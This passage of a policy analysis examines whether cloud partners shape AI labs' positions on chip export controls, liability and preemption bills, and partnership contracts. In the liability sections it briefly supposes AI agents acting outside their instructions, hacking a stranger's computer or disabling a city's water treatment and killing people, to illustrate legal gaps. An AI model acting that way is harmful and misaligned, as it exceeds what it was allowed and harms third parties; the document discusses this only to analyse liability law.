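The priority was perhaps not worth much to Microsoft and Amazon at the time, because a company with no electricity for more chips gains little from being first in the queue. Brookings quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, telling investors on 29 October that Microsoft had not really been short of processors: "We were short the space or the power." A day later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also named power as the likely bottleneck, but expected that it might become chips again. The exemption for foreign data centres was probably more valuable to both companies, though neither is known to have said so.

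In February Microsoft had asked for security standards without caps on its foreign data centres. The GAIN exemption offered something very similar, so Microsoft could support the bill without changing its position. Anthropic could too, because it had always wanted to restrict chips for China. The two companies still disagreed over caps in friendly countries, but the bill did not address them.

### The case against the bill and what happened to it

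Brookings objected that a right of first refusal damages a market even when nobody exercises it. A foreign buyer will not spend months negotiating if an American company can take the chips at the last moment, so American chipmakers would get lower prices. Foreign chipmakers would also learn from the public notice of each deal whom to approach. And a supplier that honestly expected no backlog could look dishonest a year later if a factory in Taiwan had fallen behind.

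Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors. It argued against a bill that both companies supported, so the donations are little reason to distrust its argument.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* called the bill protectionism because it would restrict chips that the government already considered safe enough to sell to China. It also disputed the claim of a shortage. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips, and Nvidia insisted that foreign sales never deprived American customers. Anthropic had told the Commerce Department in April that chip supply constrained American labs. These claims can all be partly true, since a cloud company may have chips in a warehouse that it lacks the power to run, while a lab waits for that company to provide computing capacity.

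CSIS went too far in saying the bill would bring back key features of the Diffusion Rule. That rule limited where cloud companies could put their chips and how many chips most countries could import. It did not give anyone the right to take over another buyer's order, as the bill would. Microsoft opposed the rule but supported the bill, which makes little sense if the two were as similar as CSIS suggests.

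Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon reportedly supported it in private. The administration opposed it, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it in Washington in early December. Negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill that month.

### The sale of H200 chips to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule on case-by-case approval.

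This was a large change from the controls that Patel and colleagues describe, under which a data centre chip needed a licence for China once its total processing performance reached 4,800, and the government refused nearly all applications. The H200's performance is more than three times that threshold. The January rule kept a weaker form of the GAIN AI Act's priority for Americans. Exporters had to certify that US supply was sufficient and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers, but American buyers did not get a right to take over a Chinese order.

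At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei told Bloomberg that the decision was crazy and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". No public reaction was found from Microsoft, Amazon, Google or OpenAI.

Microsoft's silence on the president's announcement is awkward, because only weeks earlier it had supported a bill to put Chinese buyers last. It may have been satisfied with the conditions on US supply. It may also have been willing to criticise a bill's opponents in Congress but not the president. Vormedal and Meckling would expect strategic support to weaken in this way when the politics change, though Microsoft did not withdraw its support for putting Chinese buyers last.

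The Washington Sun reported in early December 2026 that lawmakers were again considering stricter chip controls for the new annual defence bill and wanted Trump's approval before going ahead. Trump therefore had much the same influence over the outcome as in 2025, when his administration's opposition helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act. No public statement on the new provisions was found from any of the five companies.

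### Anthropic after Nvidia's investment

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is a useful test of investor influence, because Nvidia wanted looser export controls on AI chips and Anthropic was campaigning against loosening them. On 18 November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, in the same deal that made Microsoft an investor. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, running on Nvidia's chips. If investors can soften a lab's positions on regulation, Anthropic should have become quieter about chip exports after the deal.

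Before the deal, Anthropic had asked the government to stop Nvidia selling China its H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and then reversed course in July. Later that month, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of Trump's plan but called strict export controls one of the "crucial next steps". Anthropic also supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed.

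Two weeks after the deal, on 2 December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Chhabra (2025) quoted Xi Jinping, China's leader, admitting to a shortage of "key core technologies", and warned that China was mobilising vast resources to catch up. The argument for denying China chips depends on that shortage. Amodei's later remark at Davos criticised sales of Nvidia's own product and was harsher than anything in the 2025 submissions.

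So Anthropic did not soften its criticism in the two months after the deal, when any effect of the new money should have been easiest to see. The H200 decision makes the comparison with its earlier statements less exact, because it gave Anthropic much more to criticize than the H20 had. Anthropic might have reacted strongly to it even if it was becoming a milder critic overall.

Nvidia might also have had little hold over Anthropic in particular, because Google's and Amazon's chips gave Anthropic an alternative. Nvidia's investment was "up to" $10 billion, so some of the money might come later. That could have made Anthropic cautious, but Nvidia also wanted a fast-growing customer for its chips. It is not known whether Nvidia ever asked Anthropic to change its position, but Anthropic did not stay silent on export controls, the issue Nvidia cared about most, even though Nvidia had billions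 of dollars at stake.

OpenAI is a less helpful comparison because it had been asking for looser rules on most countries since March 2025, before Nvidia announced a plan that September to invest up to $100 billion in it. After the announcement, OpenAI took no known position on either the GAIN AI Act or the H200 decision, but its silence does not show that Nvidia's money changed anything.

| Company | AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025 | GAIN AI Act, September to December 2025 | H200 sales to China, December 2025 and January 2026 |
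|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January: able to comply (EMEA Tribune). February: drop the caps, keep the security standards (Microsoft) | Public support (*Wall Street Journal*) | No position found |
| Amazon | No position of its own found | Private support, reported from unnamed sources (*Wall Street Journal*) | No position found |
| Google | March: too heavy a burden on American cloud providers (Google) | No comment (The Decoder) | No position found |
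| OpenAI | March: keep the tiers, move more countries into tier one, drop country caps (Lehane) | No position found | No position found |
| Anthropic | March: lower the no-licence threshold (Anthropic). April: keep the rule, with no pause (Anthropic) | Support (The Decoder) | January: strongly against (Amodei at Davos) |

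## Liability for harm and the override of state laws

Liability rules can create a conflict between a partner and its own lab, because a law that protects one of them from a lawsuit may leave the other to pay. Conflicts over chip rules are mostly between the partners and Nvidia or foreign cloud companies.

### Who can be sued

In the earlier example of a hospital's Claude-based scheduling assistant, the patient could sue Anthropic as the developer, Amazon as the host and reseller, or the software firm and the hospital as deployers. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the defendant was careless. Under strict product liability, everyone who sold a defective product on its way to the customer, including the shop, can be liable even if they were careful.

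Amazon has faced the second kind of claim before. In 2020 a California appeals court held it strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, although another company had sold the battery through Amazon's website. Amazon had argued that it only provided a service to the seller. It could make a similar argument about Claude, but a court could reject it again.

Courts have usually been reluctant to treat software as a product, but that is changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The 2025 ruling also kept Google in the case. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rented it computing power, but said the companies were separate and that it had not designed or run the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how responsible Google was.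 In December 2025, the estate of a murdered woman sued Microsoft and OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with her killer.

A partner that resells a lab's model would therefore like a law that sends these cases to the developer. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes close to doing this. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. Deployers would be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" the product, including for use by others. That could cover AWS when it runs Claude for a customer, and Anthropic now has enough money that Amazon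 could ask to be dismissed.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would make it harder for a cloud company to fall outside the legal definitions. Besides developers and deployers, it has a third category, "distributor", for companies that host, license or resell a frontier model but are neither its developer nor its deployer.

The companies' statements tend to place responsibility on others. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Google argued that developers often cannot see or control how others use their models, and that deployers are better placed to manage the risks. This position protects Google when a customer misuses Gemini, but helps it less when Google Cloud resells Claude, because Google might then count as a deployer. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute describes similar lobbying in Europe, where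 Google wanted duties to fall on companies further down the supply chain and OpenAI sought to limit liability for general-purpose models.

Contracts are more precise than policy papers, but the best-known contractual promises cover only copyright. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over what its Copilot assistants produced, and later extended the promise to OpenAI models sold on Azure. Amazon made a similar promise for its own models, but Anthropic made the one for Claude on AWS. Microsoft therefore accepted a risk created partly by OpenAI's models, while Amazon left the risk from Claude with Anthropic. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its own products, so its customers would have expected it to take responsibility for them.

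### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could enable attacks on infrastructure, mass-casualty events or the creation of biological and other weapons (The Markup, 2024). It also proposed a public cloud, CalCompute, as an alternative to the few large companies that rent out computing power. This gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI and Anthropic, a commercial reason to dislike the bill.

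The liability provisions changed greatly during 2024. Early versions required developers to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury and let the state attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quotes a critic who thought perjury should apply to statements about the past, not to predictions about how a general-purpose technology might behave in ten years. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the bill covered few companies and did not create broad liability.

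In its July letter to Wiener, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans, and the state to intervene before a catastrophe only if a company had no plan, lied about it or created an imminent danger. After a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic's position is more demanding than Google's because it accepted that a developer with a poor plan should share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

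In August the legislature adopted much of this. It dropped the perjury penalty and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. A company that spent at least $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would become responsible for the result. For violations that led to serious harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power could owe up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the highest penalty in the later SB 53.

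Anthropic then gave the bill qualified support, while OpenAI opposed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's objections included the burden of outside evaluations and incident reports and the risk of driving research abroad. Fortune (2024) reported that other opponents made the same argument about innovation and competitiveness. Google also opposed the bill, arguing that state oversight and mandatory evaluations would fragment regulation.

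Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, attributes the veto partly to OpenAI's lobbyists. Newsom's spokesperson told Politico that no single stakeholder determines the governor's AI policy.

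Anthropic's approval is fairly good evidence of its independence from Google. But Anthropic also improved its own position by negotiating, since it already had a published safety plan and the amended bill would have given such plans weight in court.

### The liability shield in Illinois

Illinois considered the opposite approach in 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and had published a report on its safety tests at release.

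A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurred without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. The shield covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power.

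Suppose an AI agent disables a city's water treatment and 99 people die. Their families can sue the developer for negligence. If 100 people die, the shield applies and none of the families can sue unless they prove that the developer was at least reckless. The bill therefore protects developers only when the harm is very large, whereas courts are usually stricter about highly dangerous activities. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter at all for such activities. Gabriel Weil, another liability scholar, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

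The conditions were easy to meet. A developer with a similar safety protocol of its own could qualify by signing the EU code of practice, as all five companies had, or by letting a federal agency test its models. It didn't have to publish anything for a new model if it expected no material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated.

But the shield covered only developers. A software firm that built a product on someone else's model would have had no protection, and families who could not sue the developer would have had a strong reason to sue that firm instead. The text is less clear about hyperscalers. It defines a developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, so a hyperscaler that had trained a large enough model would count. However, the conditions are written for the company that releases the model, so Amazon might not have been able to use the shield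 when it resold Claude. The prediction that labs and partners would both favour liability shields may therefore not hold for a shield that covers only developers, since it could move lawsuits from a lab to its partner.

### OpenAI's support for the shield and its reversal

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

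Anthropic opposed the bill in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, so Anthropic was rejecting a benefit worth a lot of money. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little in practice by opposing it.

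By May OpenAI had changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony for the company, obtained by Transformer (*Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

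This explanation is hard to accept. The bill required a published safety protocol and report only as conditions for getting the shield, so without the shield there was almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The two shortcuts, the EU code and a federal testing agreement, were the ones OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept in August 2025. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) criticised that request as regulatory arbitrage. OpenAI more likely wanted the shield, or at least was happy to have it, and gave it up when the reaction was worse than expected.

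The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill was in a Senate committee from 18 February and was still there in early April.

### SB 3261 and SB 315

Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

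The bill's sponsors carried its safety provisions forward in SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed in May, after Anthropic had done so. Both labs supported requiring annual audits by an independent third party, which no other state did. The auditor checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework but does not judge whether the framework is adequate. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes a supporter of the bill who considers this the next gap to close.

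Calvin had expected OpenAI to support a version without the audits and was pleasantly surprised. The trade association TechNet objected to the audits in committee because there were no national standards for auditors to apply. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, other technology trade groups also opposed the bill. It still passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most duties start in January 2027 and the audits in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

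The law neither shields developers nor gives injured people a new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Existing negligence and product liability law still applies, so the patient in the hospital example is no better or worse off. Anthropic said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that it was proud to have been the first lab to support the bill. It had opposed SB 3444 on grounds of accountability, but the law it supported left liability for harm unchanged.

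The labs' agreement did not last long. In August, OpenAI warned that the stricter Massachusetts bill would cause confusion (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

### The moratorium of 2025

Federal preemption can affect liability as much as a liability shield does, because most American liability law is state law. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI complained of 781 state AI bills that year. Companies that joined its proposed voluntary framework would have received liability protections, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Google also asked for federal preemption that month.

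In May the House passed a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as part of Trump's budget bill. PYMNTS reports that it would have barred states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including rules on design, performance and liability. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, it required nothing of companies in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower bill that would have protected developers only when licensed professionals used their products, and only if the developers published a model card and key design specifications. A doctor who relied on a bad AI recommendation would have remained liable.

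OpenAI's public support for the moratorium was cautious. When Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman about a ten-year "learning period" at the Senate hearing in May, Altman said he wasn't sure what that would mean but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were privately urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. But Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, publicly warned that month that opposing regulation would hold the field back.

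Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt. He objected to removing state laws with nothing in their place, but he wanted a federal transparency standard and accepted that it could replace those laws. The Future of Life Institute summarises this as opposition to federal preemption, which slightly overstates it.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium even though its partners Amazon and Google reportedly wanted it, and even though it would have saved Anthropic money. This is good evidence that Anthropic's partners did not set its position on this question.

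### The Great American AI Act

After the defeat, OpenAI tried to get states to pass nearly identical laws. Chris Lehane called this "reverse federalism" and told Politico that enough large states could together create a national standard. Technology companies had done the same with privacy, helping to pass similar state laws that mostly prevented people from suing.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate the use and deployment of AI.

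In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists incident reports and third-party audits, with quality standards that the commerce secretary could set. State attorneys general would enforce the federal rules. The sponsors' main argument for preemption was the need for uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

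Overriding state rules on development but not deployment would help a lab more than a partner. OpenAI mostly develops models, so a single federal law would replace many of the state rules it faces. Microsoft would get the same relief for its MAI models, but its Copilot products would remain subject to fifty states' rules on deployment. Amazon and Google also sell AI products to hospitals, banks and schools, so they would probably have preferred preemption to cover deployment too.

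Lehane (2026) welcomed the draft in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calling many of its provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". He warned states not to take on national security decisions and wanted federal testing to prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward". This aim is reasonable, since damages cannot undo a pandemic, but it also suits his company, which had recently testified for a liability shield.

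Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee. The September Senate draft, which included a duty of care for developers, would also have preempted state laws, and it stalled within weeks.

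### The liability bills of October 2026

By the autumn, politicians were more interested in helping people sue developers than in protecting developers from lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts doubted American law covered AI agents acting outside their instructions. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to, the victim has no contract with the developer and may struggle to show who was careless.

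Two proposals tried to fill this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A hyperscaler that ran its own agents would risk liability even if the model came from a lab.

Trahan released the other proposal, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the final version puts the duty on developers alone, it would suit a partner that resells a lab's model, though the partner would still be exposed to lawsuits over the models it builds itself. Trahan had also helped write the June draft, which offered developers relief from state rules.

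The proposals became more important in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the party is preparing legislation on company liability for January.

### Where each lab stood

In 2025, OpenAI's position on preempting state laws was closer to Microsoft's than to Anthropic's, and closer to Amazon's and Google's than Anthropic's was. Anthropic also disagreed with Google over SB 1047, while OpenAI agreed with Google. The comparison on SB 1047 is incomplete without Microsoft's and Amazon's positions.

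In 2026 OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position, first by dropping the liability shield and then by accepting audits. The timing suggests that it was responding to politics, since preemption had failed in Congress and the shield had been badly received. Nothing links the change to Microsoft. On the Illinois law, the two labs ended up closer to each other than to the trade associations that opposed it.

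In the table, "not checked" means that there was no search for the company's position, so it may well have stated one publicly.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Preemption, 2025 | Illinois bills, 2026 | Federal drafts, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August: against (Future of Life Institute) | March: for federal preemption (Future of Life Institute) | April: for SB 3444 (Tolomia). May: against its shield, for SB 315 (Transformer) | July: favourable to the Great American AI Act (Lehane). CLAIM Act: not checked |
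| Microsoft | Not checked | June: reportedly lobbied for the moratorium (*Financial Times*) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic | July: support if amended (letter to Wiener). August: benefits probably outweigh costs (Future of Life Institute) | May and June: against the moratorium (Albergotti; Amodei in the *New York Times*) | April: against SB 3444, for SB 3261 (Munis). Later: for SB 315 (Dougherty) | Not checked |
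| Google | Against (Future of Life Institute) | March: for federal preemption (Future of Life Institute). June: reportedly lobbied for the moratorium (*Financial Times*) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | Not checked | June: reportedly lobbied for the moratorium (*Financial Times*) | Not checked | Not checked |

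## What the partnership contracts allow the investors to do

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's final prospectus for these figures. Neither company's shares carry a vote, so any power the two companies have to affect Anthropic's policy positions must come from something other than voting.

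A partner's influence over a lab's policy positions could come from a formal right, such as a contract clause that obliges the lab to consult the partner, or from the lab's dependence on the partner. A lab that needs its partner to renew an agreement may keep quiet about a rule the partner supports, even if the agreement has no clause about policy. Proof of influence would require a record of a partner using such a right or the lab's dependence to change the lab's position on a rule, and no known public document contains one.

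### How the FTC got the contracts

The FTC staff report of January 2025 is still the best evidence of what the contracts contain. The agency ordered all five companies to hand over their agreements and side letters, explain why they had made the deals, and describe their influence over each other. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, before Microsoft invested in Anthropic or Amazon in OpenAI, so no comparable study of those two partnerships exists.

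A company can choose what to disclose in a press release, but not in its answer to a compulsory order. However, FTC staff had to protect trade secrets, so they often attributed a term only to "at least one" partnership and redacted the details. In one sentence, they wrote that a partnership gave the hyperscaler input on something, but they redacted the subject. It could be public policy, though a commercial subject is much more likely.

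The orders covered product launches, prices, access to products, hiring and board seats, but did not mention lobbying or public policy. They covered material that the companies had given to governments only in connection with inquiries into the partnerships and related topics. A company could therefore have complied fully without producing any emails about a Senate bill, so the lack of policy examples in the staff report is weak evidence that no partner ever applied pressure.

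In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, FTC commissioner Holyoak (2025) suggested that a future study could examine whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers contain terms that reshape consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. Her suggestion is close to the subject of this section, but it concerned what a chatbot tells its users rather than what a lab tells Congress, and she made no finding on it. Holyoak also dissented from the chapter on the partnerships' possible effects on competition, but valued the study's new detail about the deals.

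### How each term could reach a policy position

The table's second column draws on the staff report. The other two columns are inferences from what such terms normally allow. Not every partnership had every term.

| Term | What the partner learns | Who can refuse what | What the lab could lose in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and a cut of revenue | The lab's financial results | A partner without votes cannot block a decision | A willing buyer when it next sells shares |
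| Consultation and advance notice | Important decisions before the public hears of them | The lab has to listen but can go ahead | Goodwill |
| Observer seat on the board | What the directors discuss | An observer can object but not vote | Goodwill |
| Exclusivity and parity | When new models will be ready | The partner can refuse to let the lab use another cloud or launch elsewhere first | Exceptions to the exclusivity |
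| Spending commitments | How much computing power the lab will need | The lab cannot stop paying; the partner can refuse to supply more than it promised | Extra chips in a shortage, and future discounts |
| Access to technology and sales data | Model designs, customer numbers and weekly revenue | Depends on the contract | Its technical lead over the partner's own models |

Advance notice is the right most directly connected to policy. If a contract counted endorsing a bill as an important decision, the partner could object before the lab announced its endorsement, though the lab could ignore the objection. FTC staff added that partners had used their consultation rights to varying degrees, but gave no examples involving legislation.

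Parity terms work less directly. One contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. Under such a term, a government request to delay a release also affects the partner, so both companies have a reason to want the same rules on pre-release review, without either having to persuade the other.

The information could also shape a partner's own lobbying. One hyperscaler described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. A cloud company that knows where a lab will want data centres in three years can estimate what an export control would cost them both and use the estimate to persuade either the lab or the government. It does not need a contractual right to approach officials. Amazon approached them in June 2026 with a warning about Anthropic's models.

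### Microsoft's shrinking rights over OpenAI

The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, two months before both companies asked for licensing. Hoffman could have helped the companies reach the same position, but there is no evidence that the two boards discussed licensing through him.

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Satya Nadella offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. The board reinstated Altman within days. FTC staff quote Nadella as telling an interviewer at the time that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow". This is probably the clearest known case of a partner using a lab's dependence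 on it, though the dispute was about who ran the company, not about regulation.

Microsoft then gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". Those subjects overlap with regulation, so the meetings could also be a way to influence OpenAI's policy positions, although the companies have not published what they discussed.

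The timing offers little evidence that Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board affected OpenAI's policy positions. While Microsoft held the seat, the Commerce Department was taking comments on customer checks. Microsoft submitted comments, but OpenAI is not known to have done so. OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, a month after Microsoft gave up the seat. Britain's competition authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

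Microsoft's strongest remaining rights concerned where OpenAI could buy computing power and how it could restructure. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and the negotiations became hostile. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. OpenAI was therefore not deferring to Microsoft, even though it depended heavily on the company.

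The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI's new commercial company. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so the stake does not give Microsoft control of the board. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity.

That agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and to serve American national security customers through its API on any cloud. A commercial contract can therefore limit a lab's choices on matters that legislators also want to regulate. But these terms do not restrict which laws OpenAI can argue for.

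The April 2026 agreement loosened the partnership further by ending Microsoft's exclusivity. None of its published terms gives Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's policy positions.

### Amazon's and Google's rights at Anthropic

Anthropic designed its share structure to keep control away from its largest investors, and Amazon and Google have no role in the voting arrangements described here. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

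Some unconfirmed press accounts say Amazon has a seat on Anthropic's board. The non-voting shares described in Anthropic's registration statement make this doubtful. A separate contract could still let Amazon appoint a director, but no such clause is known. Lichtenberg's account of the final prospectus describes Amazon as an investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, and does not mention a board seat.

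According to the investment platform Allocations, court disclosures reported in early 2025 indicated that Google had no voting control, board seat or observer rights at Anthropic. Fortune reported that a contract also capped Google's stake at 15 percent. In November 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

Amazon also accepted a limit, and can convert the notes it holds into shares only while its stake is no higher than 12 percent. That figure is probably calculated on a different basis from the 14.6 percent in the prospectus. Amazon could have waived the cap for the public offering but chose not to. Converting all the notes would have raised its stake to 23.6 percent.

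More of Amazon's and Google's potential power lies in the conditions on money they have not yet paid. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including an investors' rights agreement and financing agreements with both companies. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on amounts of computing capacity. The targets are missing from the filed agreements. Securities rules let a company black out immaterial terms that it treats as private or confidential.

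An investor has less room to punish a lab when its investment depends on numerical targets than when it can withdraw at will. If Anthropic reaches the revenue target, Google cannot easily withhold the money over a comment on chip exports that it dislikes. Amazon's condition may be less neutral, because Amazon presumably delivers the capacity that the target measures, so slow delivery could also delay the investment.

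The main cloud contracts are not among the exhibits that Rijo lists, so outsiders cannot see when Amazon or Google could delay or suspend service. The partners' own filings add little. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that only four, including Amazon's but none of Google's, appeared by name in both sides' filings.

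### What Anthropic could lose

The final prospectus warns that cloud providers may put Anthropic's computing needs behind their own or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This could apply to Amazon, which has invested in OpenAI. But companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning does not mean that Amazon has ever put Anthropic's needs second.

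Changing suppliers takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and FTC staff found that one of its programmers was still labeling a change to its public code "move to azure" 17 months later. The label applies to only one code repository, so it doesn't show how long the whole move took. A lab in the middle of such a move would have good reason to avoid a quarrel with its old supplier.

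Anthropic also depends on its partners for sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the prospectus says the arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. The marketplace share is falling. It was 48 percent in the first half of the year, and Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, slightly more than in the first half, so the share must have dropped to about 40 percent in the third quarter.

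### What the partners could lose

In 2024, a hyperscaler could be relaxed about losing a lab. One wrote in an internal document that it could resell the computers it was building for its partner or use them itself. This fallback works best during a chip shortage, when other customers are waiting and the lab would struggle to find replacements. If there were spare chips, the lab could leave more easily and the hyperscaler might be left with unused data centres.

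By 2026, a partner that damaged Anthropic's business over a policy dispute had much more to lose, because it would reduce the value of its own investment. Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from its Anthropic shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion.

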